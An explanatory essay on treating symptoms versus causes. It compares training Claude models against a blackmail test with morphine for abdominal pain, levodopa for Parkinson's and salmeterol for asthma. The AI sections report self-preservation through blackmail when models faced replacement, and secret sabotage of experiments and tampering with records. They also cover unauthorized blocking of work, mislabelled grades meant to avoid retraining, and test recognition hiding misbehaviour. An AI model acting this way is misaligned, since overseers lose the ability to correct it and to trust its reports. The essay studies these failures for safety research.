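Schultzberg simulated this failure with a form of reward hacking in which changes raise the test score without helping users. From the seventh round onward, once test gains passed a certain point, larger ones were associated with smaller gains for users. The company still shipped about 19 of every 150 proposed changes in each round. Of those, 31% had no benefit or did harm, although the rule was supposed to limit that share to 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in fewer than 2% of simulated runs.

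He proposes running A/B tests on a random sample of the approved changes. When the company audited 40% of them, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four rounds after it began. The sample has to be random because a company that audited only the changes it already doubted would learn little about the ones it trusted. The audits need not delay a release, since they can run while most users receive the new version. The European Commission's demand for PREVAIL's results after approving obicetrapib has a similar purpose, though it checks one drug rather than a sample of all the drugs approved on the basis of LDL.

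Audits matter more when developers can see the test and adjust to it. A team that keeps revising a change until its score just clears the threshold will ship more changes with little margin for error. Training a model directly on a test, such as one that tempts it to blackmail someone, optimizes the score even more strongly.

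## Training a model against a blackmail test

Anthropic trained two of its released models on scenarios that closely resembled a blackmail test. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then scored almost perfectly on the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models that were never trained on such scenarios.

### A shutdown notice and an affair

In the test, the model works as an assistant at a fictional company and can read the company's email. Some messages imply that a new AI system will soon replace the model. Others reveal that the engineer responsible for the replacement is having an affair. The model has instructions to consider how its actions will affect its goals in the long term.

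Claude Opus 4 often threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic's safety report on the model, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, gives a blackmail rate of 84% even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

According to Anthropic, earlier Claude models often acknowledged in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then decided that their goals justified it. Models from other companies, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also resorted to blackmail. Anthropic later added tests that tempted a model to sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 also failed these tests.

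As of September 2025, Anthropic had not seen Claude do anything comparable in real use. The test was useful as a marker of how a model might behave with more power and less supervision.

### Three explanations for the blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior. Training for other skills might have had harmful effects that spread. Or the safety training might have missed some situations, where the model fell back on habits from pretraining. They think this gap was largely responsible, because training on chat had not prepared the model for a test with software tools and nobody to talk to.

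Pretraining text includes a lot of science fiction in which an AI turns against people. The researchers think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

They found some support for this by changing the AI's name. In a test that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave it a random name than when it was called Claude. Safety training seems to have tied good behavior partly to a character with that name. The model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the character's training was also incomplete.

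A second experiment tested the gap more directly. The researchers trained a model to refuse harmful requests, then repeated the training with the same requests but added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to the prompts. The tools were never useful for answering the requests, but misconduct on the blackmail test and the two related tests fell somewhat faster with the additions, as we would expect if the original training had been too narrow.

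The researchers also followed a smaller model through reinforcement learning on safety tasks. Its behavior improved, even in a version that had received no special preparation. If the safety rewards had been causing blackmail, the model's behavior should have gotten worse. But the researchers left training for other skills out of these runs, so the results are weaker evidence against the second explanation.

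Much of the remaining evidence is that better safety training reduced the misconduct. This suggests but doesn't prove that a gap in safety training caused it, just as relief from aspirin doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused the headache. The gap is the best supported of the three explanations, though the others may have contributed.

### Refusals, reasons and advice

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses to such scenarios, using another model to remove any in which the assistant acted unethically. Average misconduct on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

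The results were even weaker when the researchers selected responses with the model that Anthropic used to score answers in reinforcement learning. They believe this grader, like Claude, was poor at judging how an assistant should behave in such situations, which would limit its ability to correct Claude.

Changing the reasoning in the examples helped. While generating the responses, the researchers added an instruction to be open, oppose deception, argue against unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. They removed this instruction before training, so the model learned from the responses alone. In one example, an assistant faced replacement because of an unfair performance measure. It considered its obligations, then planned to finish its urgent work, document the problem and raise it through proper channels. Responses generated without the instruction tended to leave out the unethical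 option or include less reasoning about why it was wrong.

Training on the best set of these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of text reduced it to about 1%. The researchers got similar results after cutting every set to 8,000 examples, so more data alone does not explain the first improvement.

They then tried examples that looked much less like the tests. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the assistant has no goal of its own at stake and no tools to misuse. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses disrupt more of the network without human approval. The assistant discusses the risks but leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

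| Examples added in training | Text, in millions of word pieces | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Refusals of similar temptations | 30 | 15% |
| Refusals with better reasoning | About 29 | About 3% |
| More refusals with better reasoning | About 85 | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked about as well on the tests as training on 28 times as much text about similar temptations. The model trained on the advice also did best overall on a broader held-out audit, in which another model sets up many kinds of situations and looks for misbehavior.

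The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer to follow it more closely. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, almost as high as with no added training. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate to only 2%, an increase that could be due to chance.

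Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning along with the right answers. The results fit that explanation, but rewriting an answer can change its tone, detail and recommendations as well as its reasons. The experiment shows that the rewriting mattered, but it is less clear which of these changes made the difference.

### Stories about better-behaved AI

If the behavior came from habits learned in pretraining, training on new text of the same general kind might change those habits. The researchers tested this on a base model, which had completed pretraining but had not yet learned to act as an assistant. They trained it on documents Claude had written about the constitution and on fiction about AI systems that behaved well, then gave it a small amount of ordinary chat training.

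Training on a large collection of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is much higher than the 22% in the previous experiments because it covers only blackmail and comes from a model with much less safety training. Many of the stories, which were not about blackmail, showed an AI handling difficult conversations calmly, with narration explaining its thoughts. Adding about 12,000 of these reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the emphasis on calm mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have had the same effect.

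The benefit also lasted through later reinforcement learning on safety tasks, which could have erased it but instead improved the models further. However, the models didn't fully adopt the character described in their training text. They gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did this.

This is an upstream fix only if the researchers are right about the cause. The new documents add better examples to the pretraining data but leave the old science fiction in place. That corrects the problem if the data lacked good examples, but if the old stories were doing the harm, the new ones may just outweigh them.

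### Two deceptive acts in 52,000 prompts

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the tests. Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively twice in about 52,000 test prompts. That result alone would suggest that Anthropic had solved the problem.

Kutasov and colleagues give evidence that the improvement on the blackmail test did not extend to other situations. In their experiments, training directly on scenarios similar to the test did not reduce misconduct on the automated audits. Sonnet 4.5 itself also misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations unlike its training. As with the drugs that raised HDL cholesterol, a large improvement in the marker predicted the outcome poorly.

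Sonnet 4.5's tendency to recognize tests is another reason for doubt. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model for deception, couldn't rule out that this tendency partly explained its good results. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which steering the model to suppress its recognition of tests raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%, though side effects of the steering may have contributed.

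Haiku 4.5 recognized the tests so often that Anthropic declined to publish its full results on them. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* reports that the model behaved almost perfectly, but that Anthropic didn't trust this as evidence of how the model would act in a real emergency. A bad result would still have been worrying. Similarly, when a patient has taken a drug for fever, a high temperature is still a sign of trouble, but a normal one is much less reassuring than usual.

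Training on thousands of similar scenarios could have taught both models to recognize the tests. But two models are too few to show that it did, and other parts of their training may have taught them this instead.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that direct training can make misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common. An invented example shows how much harder. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of test scenarios and 20% of other risky situations. A developer who runs 100 test scenarios will almost certainly notice. Direct training then reduces misconduct to 1% on the test but only to 18% elsewhere. The chance that the same 100 scenarios reveal nothing is now

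0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The model is nearly as dangerous as before, but the developer has a better than one-in-three chance of seeing a perfect score. This masking is worse when the developer has no other test.

### When training on the fault is sensible

Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a weakness to one jailbreak (a way of wording a request that gets a model to provide help it should refuse). They objected to training on the blackmail scenarios because they saw the blackmail as a sign of a much broader failure.

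With a known jailbreak, the behavior on the test can be the harm itself. If people are using a particular wording to get dangerous instructions, training the model to refuse it removes a real danger. The developer can also write many variations of the wording and cover most of the cases that matter. Searching for a deeper cause would take longer, and people could keep using the jailbreak in the meantime.

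Direct training also loses less information in this case. If the weakness really is confined to one wording, the developer could learn little from it about the rest of the model. By contrast, the blackmail test was mainly useful as a warning, and training against it made it less useful for that purpose. The training also did little to reduce existing harm, because Anthropic had seen no such blackmail in real use.

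A developer still has to find out whether a fault is narrow. Anthropic's assessment of the Claude 4 models also found that they had become easier to jailbreak in general, and blocking one wording would not have fixed that. The developer can check by trying unrelated jailbreaks before and after the training. If they fail both times, the known wording was probably an isolated fault. If many work, the developer has a broader problem to investigate, but still has good reason to block the known wording right away.

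When the cause is unclear, Kutasov and colleagues propose one and test it. For example, if they suspect a particular set of training tasks is responsible, they train the model with and without those tasks and compare the results. They then look for a fix that works on a held-out test, and watch for unexpected effects when they apply it to a full-sized model.

### Weaker results at OpenAI

If stories about AI shape how a model behaves, training it on stories where AI behaves well should improve its behavior, and stories where AI behaves badly should worsen it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested both predictions. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and the training that follows it.

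The researchers used a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing to behave well and another on 230,000 about AI systems choosing to behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, but left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

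On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the copy trained on good documents did best and the copy trained on bad ones did worst, as expected. The effect mostly disappeared on less similar tests. On five of seven chat tests, the good and bad documents led to similar behavior. When the three copies carried out tasks as agents, their average results did not differ significantly.

Blackmail was a partial exception, since the copy trained on good documents did better than the one trained on bad documents. But both did better than the copy trained on neither, which is some evidence against the idea that stories about bad AI cause blackmail. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make good and bad AI behavior more salient to the model, which could help it learn better behavior later. The documents might also have made the models better at recognizing tests, and the researchers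 did not control for this.

Both companies used more than 300 million tokens in their largest experiments, so the amount of text doesn't explain why Anthropic's results were stronger. Anthropic's documents were about its constitution and a specific character, Claude, while OpenAI's were stories and articles about various fictional AI systems. Anthropic then trained the model to answer as an assistant. The later training also differed between the companies, and Anthropic's documents may have worked partly because safety training built on them. Swapping the documents between the two companies' experiments would help separate these explanations.

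Some of OpenAI's agent tests also measured whether models would cheat on impossible coding tasks, a problem that Anthropic's methods were never expected to fix. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Other tests measured secret rule-breaking, which is closer to the misconduct Anthropic was trying to prevent, but the documents brought no consistent improvement there either.

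OpenAI's results therefore weaken the claim that pretraining habits explain the blackmail and make it unlikely that stories alone are a general remedy. They are a weaker challenge to Anthropic's advice training or its combination of methods, which OpenAI did not test.

### Different misconduct in newer models

By May 2026, Anthropic had used the new methods on every model it had released since Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail test and the related tests without training on similar scenarios, and Anthropic judged its overall rate of misaligned behavior to be lower than that of any other recent frontier model. Anthropic had improved other parts of the training at the same time, so the new methods may not be the only cause of these results.

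To find failures that the old tests would have missed, Lynch and colleagues then invented new situations and revised them to bring out bad behavior in models from six companies. They warn against using their rates of bad behavior to rank the models, because they searched for it more in some models than in others.

In one scenario, an AI research assistant had objected to an experiment on another model, and its team had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, for example by replacing a file so that the experiment would do nothing while appearing to succeed. Five Claude models never interfered secretly in 100 runs, but in 39 of them they blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. In another scenario, a company founder asked the assistant to help hide a payment to himself, and the Claude models tampered with company records in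 14 of 100 runs.

Claude models did worse when they had to grade other models. The researchers showed them conversations in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds and asked whether that model had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt warned that Anthropic would use this label to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. It did so in 16.7% of cases when the prompt said that the label "compliant" would lead to this training instead. In some cases the model identified the correct answer in its reasoning, then rejected it because of what the training would do.

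The new training seems to have transferred well to the kind of self-interested blackmail that prompted it, but less well to harm that a model considers morally justified. Teaching a model ethical reasons might make it more willing to act on its own moral judgment. Nobody tested this experimentally, and the Claude 4 models were already prone to report wrongdoing to outsiders before Anthropic adopted the new methods, which is some evidence against it. The grading experiment used refusals that Claude models tend to consider justified, so models from other companies might show the same bias on subjects they treat as important.

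A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a valid label. That is an improvement for anyone who needs trustworthy grades, since a missing label is easier to notice than a false one. But the stricter definition didn't remove the bias. In a separate experiment that kept the looser definition and gave the models an explicit option to decline, several Claude models still gave wrong labels, in up to 26.7% of cases. This kind of bias could also affect attempts to fix it, because Anthropic relies on Claude to filter and rewrite training examples and to grade the audits that check the result.

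## Treating symptoms in abdominal pain, Parkinson's disease and asthma

Training against the blackmail test removed a warning sign but left much of the underlying problem. Doctors take a similar risk when they relieve a symptom, because pain or breathlessness may be how they learn that a disease is getting worse. This risk matters much more in some conditions than in others. Doctors now give morphine for severe abdominal pain before they know its cause, and they prescribe levodopa for Parkinson's disease for the rest of a patient's life. But asthma experts advise against inhalers that only open the airways.

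### Morphine before the diagnosis

When someone comes to a hospital with sudden abdominal pain, a doctor presses on the abdomen to find out where it hurts and whether the muscles stiffen. This helps distinguish an inflamed appendix, which may need an operation, from something that will pass. In 1921, the surgeon Zachary Cope warned colleagues against giving drugs, such as morphine, that might hide these signs and delay surgery.

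The advice made sense at the time. Morphine often came in doses of 30 or 60 milligrams, according to TheNNT's *Opiates Given During the Evaluation of Abdominal Pain*, while most later trials used 5 to 15. Cope also worked before antibiotics, CT scans and drugs that reverse the effects of morphine. But the practice continued after these conditions changed. In surveys from around 2000, two in three surgeons still thought painkillers interfered with diagnosis. Most emergency doctors thought careful use was safe, yet three in four of those doctors withheld opioids until a surgeon had seen the patient.

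Gallagher, Esses and colleagues (2006), in *Randomized Clinical Trial of Morphine in Acute Abdominal Pain*, tested the old advice in a Bronx emergency department. They randomly assigned 160 adults to an injection of either morphine (up to 10 milligrams) or salt water. Their pain was severe, with a median rating of 98 or 99 out of 100. Fifteen minutes later, the rating had fallen by a median of 33 points with morphine and 2 with salt water. A doctor who had not seen the patient before and did not know what the injection contained then took a history and examined the abdomen. The doctor chose the single most likely diagnosis without scans or blood tests.

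The researchers waited at least six weeks to establish what had been wrong with each patient. Two of them, who also did not know which patients had received morphine, then judged whether the first diagnosis contained an error that could have harmed the patient. They counted 11 such errors in each group, so by this standard the doctors were right about 67 of 78 patients on morphine (86%) and 64 of 75 on salt water (85%).

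### How large an error the trials could have missed

With only 153 patients in the analysis, such a close match could still hide a real difference. The margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 78 + 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 75) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points in each direction. Morphine might have improved accuracy by 12 points or reduced it by 11, which would mean one more dangerous misdiagnosis for every nine patients. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 2,100 patients. Gallagher and colleagues had planned their trial to detect a 20-point improvement, not to rule out a small harm.

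Other trials are evidence against a large harm. The table combines results that Gallagher and colleagues collected with later results from *Efficacy and Safety of Opioid Analgesia in Acute Abdominal Presentations* (Payne and Neupane, 2026). The trials used different definitions of a correct diagnosis, and the 1999 trial counted correct decisions about whether to operate.

| Year | Patients | Correct with opioid | Correct with placebo |
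|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 100 hospital inpatients | 96% | 82% |
| 1996 | 71 adults | 80% | 61% |
| 1997 | 48 adults | 91% | 94% |
| 1999 | 340 people with suspected appendicitis | 89% | 91% |
| 2002 | 60 children | 83% | 77% |
| 2003 | 74 adults | 64% | 67% |
| 2005 | 63 children | 88% | 84% |
| 2006 | 153 adults | 86% | 85% |
| 2012 | 80 adults aged 65 or over | 80% | 78% |
| 2012 | 210 adults, some on a non-opioid drug | 96% | 94% |

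Wellbery's *Tips from Other Journals* summarizes a 2006 analysis that pooled the trials then available. The analysis's best estimate was one additional management error for every 909 patients given an opioid, with an upper end of one in 28. Even the upper figure may be too high, because the analysis may have counted some reasonable exploratory operations as errors.

Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, reached a similar conclusion. Its review covered eight trials with 922 patients, according to TheNNT's *Opiate Analgesia for Acute Abdominal Pain*. Cochrane's summary, *The use of analgesia for acute abdominal pain (AAP) does not mask clinical findings*, concludes that opioids relieve pain without increasing the risk of a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision. There was less evidence about delay, which was Cope's specific fear. The 2007 edition of the review had too little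 information to tell whether opioids delay the decision to operate, as Kripke noted in *Cochrane Briefs*.

The title of Cochrane's summary is too strong, because in the 2006 analysis, examination findings were about one and a half times as likely to change in patients who received opioids. Payne and Neupane also describe a trial in which radiologists pressed an ultrasound probe over the gallbladder to check for pain, a standard sign of inflammation. In three patients, they reported that pain medication had made the sign impossible to interpret.

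But a changed examination can also lead to a better diagnosis. In another trial, doctors revised their first diagnosis for 10 of 46 patients after an injection of the opioid tramadol, compared with 2 of 49 after a placebo. Two of the ten revisions caused confusion, but eight brought the doctor closer to the final diagnosis, possibly because a patient in less pain is easier to examine.

Payne and Neupane conclude that the trials cannot rule out an important effect on accuracy, but that doctors should not routinely delay pain relief because of it. That seems right, because the patient's pain is severe and certain, while the risk to the diagnosis is uncertain and probably small. Doctors also have other ways to find the cause, such as a CT scan, which shows an inflamed appendix whether or not it hurts. Four in five of the patients in the Bronx trial had one. The doctors in the trial made their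 first diagnosis without scans, so in ordinary practice a scan gives hospitals another chance to catch a mistake, though patients at a clinic without a scanner have less protection.

### Levodopa and the fear that it speeds the disease

In Parkinson's disease, brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical that helps control movement, gradually die. Patients become slow and stiff, and many develop a tremor. They take levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, along with carbidopa, which keeps much of the levodopa from being converted elsewhere in the body. The treatment makes up for some of the missing dopamine but does not bring back the cells.

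Doctors have often put off prescribing levodopa because it can cause involuntary movements, called dyskinesia. They also had reason to wonder whether it worsened the disease itself. In the ELLDOPA trial, published in 2004, investigators gave patients one of three doses of levodopa or a placebo for 40 weeks. *Levodopa treatment*, a review of the drug's effects, reports that all three doses relieved symptoms and that higher doses helped more. The highest dose also caused dyskinesia.

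The investigators then stopped the treatment for two weeks so that its immediate effect could wear off. Patients who had taken levodopa were still doing better than those who had taken the placebo. The drug may have slowed the disease, or two weeks may have been too short for the relief to disappear, as noted in a commentary described in The Hospitalist's *LEAP supports today's practice standards*.

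However, brain scans from the same trial suggested that patients on levodopa were losing dopamine nerve endings faster. The scans used a protein on those nerve endings as a marker, and levodopa may change the protein without harming the cells, so the treatment itself could have distorted the result.

### How a delayed start separates relief from a change in the disease

A delayed-start trial avoids taking patients off the drug. One group takes it from the beginning, while the other takes a placebo in the first phase and the drug in the second.

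Suppose that doctors score symptoms on a scale where higher is worse, and that without treatment the score rises by *r* points a week. The drug lowers the score by *S* points for as long as the patient takes it. It may also slow the disease by *m* points a week. If it speeds the disease up, *m* is negative. With two phases of 40 weeks each, the changes since the start of the trial are:

| | Early start | Delayed start | Early minus delayed |
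|---|---|---|---|
| Week 40 | 40r − 40m − S | 40r | −40m − S |
| Week 80 | 80r − 80m − S | 80r − 40m − S | −40m |

At week 40, a better score in the early group could come from symptom relief, slower disease progression or both. By week 80, both groups are getting the same relief, so *S* cancels out. Any remaining difference comes from the early group's extra 40 weeks on the drug, during which it could have affected the disease.

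The LEAP trial, reported in 2019, used this design. It enrolled 445 patients in the Netherlands who had been diagnosed within the previous two years and did not yet need treatment. The dose was 100 milligrams of levodopa three times a day. Symptom scores could range from 0 to 176 and averaged about 29 at the start.

By week 40, the average score had improved by 3.1 points in the early group and worsened by 2.0 in the delayed group, a gap of 5.1 points. By week 80, the early group had lost its advantage, with scores 1.0 point better than at the start, compared with 2.0 points better in the delayed group. The advantage at week 40 therefore seems to have been symptom relief, with no sign that levodopa had slowed the disease.

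The trial was better at ruling out a benefit than a harm. The 95% confidence interval for the final difference ran from 1.5 points in favor of starting early to 3.5 points in favor of waiting. Between weeks 44 and 80, scores also worsened faster in the early group, by 0.10 points a week compared with 0.03, as we would expect if levodopa speeds the disease.

The investigators had a more likely explanation, which was that patients in the delayed group had been taking levodopa for only four weeks at week 44 and were probably still improving. The calculation above assumes that relief reaches full strength immediately. From week 56 onward, the two groups worsened at similar rates.

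A second problem is that 87 of the 223 patients in the delayed group needed relief and switched to levodopa before week 40, which made the groups more alike and would have made any effect on the disease harder to detect. But an analysis limited to patients who followed the plan gave similar results. *Long-Term Follow-Up of the LEAP Study* (2024) reports no difference in disease progression between the groups over five years. Dyskinesia affected 46 of 160 patients who had started early and 62 of 161 who had waited, so there was no sign that starting early brought it on sooner. These results don't establish the effects of higher doses or of treatment that begins later in the disease.

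### Why doctors accept lifelong relief

*When is it best to start the Parkinson's drug levodopa*, a summary from the British government's health research funder, the NIHR, concludes that patients can start levodopa as soon as they need relief. American and British guidelines recommend it as the first treatment for most patients, although doctors may choose another drug for people at high risk of dyskinesia.

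Patients gain a lot from levodopa and give up little. Difficulty moving is much of what makes Parkinson's disease hard to live with, so relieving it directly improves the clinical outcome. The disease has no cure, and as of 2024 no treatment slowed it, so patients who take levodopa aren't missing a better treatment.

Levodopa makes the loss of cells less visible, but the patient and doctor already know about the disease and expect it to continue. They can also follow it in other ways, such as noticing when the usual dose is no longer enough. During LEAP's second phase, 110 patients needed an additional drug. Even if relief hides some of the worsening, it doesn't delay treatment of the underlying disease, because doctors have no such treatment to give.

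### Relievers and inflammation in asthma

During an asthma attack, the airways narrow because the muscles around them tighten and because inflammation swells their walls and produces mucus. Relievers such as salbutamol (albuterol in the United States) quickly relax the muscles but do not treat the inflammation. Inhaled steroids treat the inflammation, but patients do not feel relief within minutes of taking them, as they do with a reliever.

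Salmeterol, a drug that came into use in the early 1990s, relaxes the airway muscles for about 12 hours. McIvor, Pizzichini and colleagues (1998), in *Potential Masking Effects of Salmeterol on Airway Inflammation in Asthma*, proposed that regular use of such long-acting drugs could "mask" increasing inflammation, so that patients and doctors would take longer to recognize it.

A trial that compared salmeterol with beclomethasone, an inhaled steroid, shows how this could happen. The researchers measured eosinophils, a type of white blood cell involved in the inflammation, in the mucus that patients coughed up. With the steroid, eosinophils fell from 23% to 6% of the cells. With salmeterol, they went from 36% to 27%, which the researchers did not count as an effect. Yet salmeterol improved patients' peak flow, a measure of how fast they can breathe out, and reduced their need for other inhalers.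 Many people with asthma check their peak flow at home, so on salmeterol both their readings and their symptoms could look better while the inflammation continued.

### Thirteen deaths on salmeterol

Drugs of this kind had caused alarm before. Asthma deaths rose in several countries in the 1960s after a strong inhaler came into use, and again in the 1970s with another drug. Researchers mostly blamed overuse. In the 1990s, a 16-week British trial compared salmeterol with salbutamol. Fewer patients on salmeterol dropped out because of worsening asthma, but slightly more died of asthma, a difference that could have been due to chance.

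The Salmeterol Multicenter Asthma Research Trial (SMART; Nelson, Weiss and colleagues, 2006) was a much larger attempt to find out. Between 1996 and 2003, investigators enrolled 26,355 people in the United States and randomly assigned them to add salmeterol or a placebo to their usual treatment for 28 weeks. Participants saw a doctor once, received all their inhalers, and then had a phone call every four weeks. Only 47% were using an inhaled steroid at the start.

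| Outcome | Salmeterol (13,176 people) | Placebo (13,179 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Death or a life-threatening event from any breathing problem | 50 | 36 |
| Death from asthma | 13 | 3 |
| Death from asthma, using an inhaled steroid at the start | 4 | 3 |
| Death from asthma, not using one at the start | 9 | 0 |

The top row shows the trial's main outcome, and that difference could be due to chance. The difference in asthma deaths is less likely to be due to chance, and amounts to about one additional death for every 1,300 people who took salmeterol for 28 weeks. GlaxoSmithKline, which made the drug and sponsored the trial, stopped it after enrolling about half of the revised target of 60,000 people. The company cited slow enrollment and the results among African American participants, who had 20 deaths or life-threatening events from breathing problems on salmeterol and 5 on placebo.

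### Did salmeterol hide worsening asthma?

Several of SMART's results fit the idea of masking. People on salmeterol were slower to drop out because of worsening asthma, even though more of them died of it. Almost all the excess deaths were among people who had not been using a steroid. African American participants, who had the largest excess of severe events, were less likely than white participants to use a steroid (38% compared with 49%).

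The timing of the deaths also fits this explanation. In the first years of the trial, the investigators recruited people through advertisements, and 10 people on salmeterol and 3 on placebo died of asthma. Later, doctors enrolled their own patients, and 3 people on salmeterol and none on placebo died of asthma. Nelson and colleagues suggest that patients with an established doctor may have received better care. Those doctors could also have noticed trouble sooner.

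But all of this evidence comes from 16 deaths. The investigators compared steroid users with non-users only after seeing the results, and they warned against drawing conclusions from the comparison. They had not assigned anyone to take steroids, so users and non-users may have differed in other ways. They also classified people by their steroid use at the start of the trial, and some may have started or stopped later. Salmeterol could also have harmed some people directly, for example because of a genetic difference in their response to it. When the investigators included a further six months of follow-up, asthma deaths rose to 15 in the salmeterol group and 6 in the placebo group, a difference that chance can more easily explain.

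SMART therefore gives good reason to worry about adding salmeterol to poorly supervised treatment, but weaker evidence about why it was dangerous.

### The same kind of drug with a steroid

In 2010, the FDA ordered the four companies that sold long-acting asthma relievers to test the drugs together with an inhaled steroid. An independent committee combined the results for 36,010 patients. Half took a steroid alone for 26 weeks, and half took a steroid plus a long-acting reliever for the same period.

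Two patients died of asthma, both on the combination, which is too few to compare. Serious events (a hospital stay, a breathing tube or death from asthma) affected 0.66% of patients on the combination and 0.60% on the steroid alone, and the data were compatible with anything from a 17% decrease to a 43% increase in risk. Fewer patients on the combination had attacks that needed stronger treatment (9.8% compared with 11.7%). UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *Combination therapy for asthma in adults is safe, study confirms* reports that the FDA approved removing its most prominent warning from the combination inhalers in December 2017.

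These trials show that combining a long-acting reliever with a steroid is reasonably safe and prevents attacks, which is what a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know. They do not prove that steroids cancel a danger of salmeterol, because nobody in them took a long-acting reliever without a steroid.

### An inhaler that treats both

Many people with mild asthma don't take a steroid inhaler every day when they feel well. The SYGMA trials, published in 2018, tested an alternative to daily use. Patients took a single inhaler containing the steroid budesonide and the fast-acting reliever formoterol only when they had symptoms, so each dose they took for relief also treated the inflammation.

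SYGMA 1 randomly assigned 3,849 patients to one of three treatments for a year, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Budesonide formoterol as needed superior to terbutaline in mild asthma*. One group used the combined inhaler as needed, another used terbutaline (a reliever without a steroid), and a third took budesonide every day with terbutaline for relief.

The combined inhaler controlled symptoms only slightly better than the reliever alone. Patients using it had well-controlled asthma in 34.4% of weeks, compared with 31.1% for those using only the reliever, MDedge reported. But their rate of asthma attacks was 64% lower. A trial that measured only week-to-week symptoms would have missed most of the benefit.

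The combined inhaler changed both the reliever and the steroid, so this comparison alone doesn't show which one prevented the attacks. Patients in the third group, who took budesonide daily and used plain terbutaline for relief, had about as few attacks as those on the combined inhaler, so the steroid probably accounts for most of the reduction. They also had better control of their symptoms, but took about six times as much steroid.

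SYGMA 2 compared only the two treatments that included a steroid, in more than 4,000 patients. Severe attacks occurred at nearly the same rate, 0.11 a year with the combined inhaler and 0.12 with daily budesonide, according to EBSCO. Symptoms were again slightly better with daily treatment. Patients in these trials took their daily inhalers more reliably than people usually do, so the combined inhaler may do better against daily treatment in ordinary life.

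### The end of relief alone

The Global Initiative for Asthma (GINA), which publishes international treatment guidance, had already restricted the use of relievers alone. Its *Global Strategy for Asthma Management and Prevention 2024* (2024) explains that from 2014 GINA considered this suitable only for people with symptoms less than twice a month and no risk factors for attacks. In 2019 GINA advised against treating asthma with a short-acting reliever alone and, according to *As-needed inhaled corticosteroids in asthma* (2026), recommended a combined inhaler as needed instead.

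The current guidance goes further and makes a reliever combined with a steroid the preferred reliever in both of GINA's treatment plans, according to the chairman of its board in *World Asthma Day* (2026). The 2026 edition also no longer recommends relievers alone for children aged 6 to 11 (O'Rourke, *GINA axes SABA-only for children in 2026 update*, 2026). One reason is evidence that a combined inhaler used as needed cut moderate and severe attacks in children by nearly half compared with a reliever alone, according to Guideline Central's *May 2026 GINA asthma guideline spotlight* (2026).

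GINA kept the relief from breathlessness and added the missing treatment for inflammation, rather than leaving patients breathless so that they would notice the inflammation. Many people still cannot afford this treatment, and 96% of asthma deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, where steroid inhalers are often expensive or unavailable.

### Why the verdicts differ

All three treatments relieve suffering, so each has some value even if it does nothing for the disease. They differ in how much other harm remains and what doctors can do about it.

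| | Abdominal pain | Parkinson's disease | Asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the symptom the harm?** | Partly; a missed diagnosis can be worse | To a large extent | Partly; an attack can kill |
| **Can relief hide a worsening disease?** | Perhaps, for a few hours | Partly, but doctors expect the worsening | Probably, for months |
| **Are there other ways to see the disease?** | Scans and blood tests | Regular examinations and the need for more drugs | Tests of mucus; peak flow is less reliable on a reliever |
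| **Can doctors treat the cause?** | Often, for example by surgery | No | They can treat the inflammation |
| **Verdict** | Relieve the pain and keep looking | Relieve the symptoms for life | Relieve the symptoms and treat the inflammation |

A second measure of a disease is useful only if treating the symptoms does not directly change that measure. Morphine relieves abdominal pain without changing a CT scan, but salmeterol improves peak flow along with asthma symptoms, so a good peak flow reading may be falsely reassuring. For the same reason, a developer who suppresses a behavior in a language model needs a held-out test.

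Masking symptoms is also much more dangerous when nobody is due to check on the patient. Someone who receives morphine in an emergency department has doctors nearby who are still looking for the cause of the pain, whereas most people in SMART were at home with a 28-week supply of inhalers.
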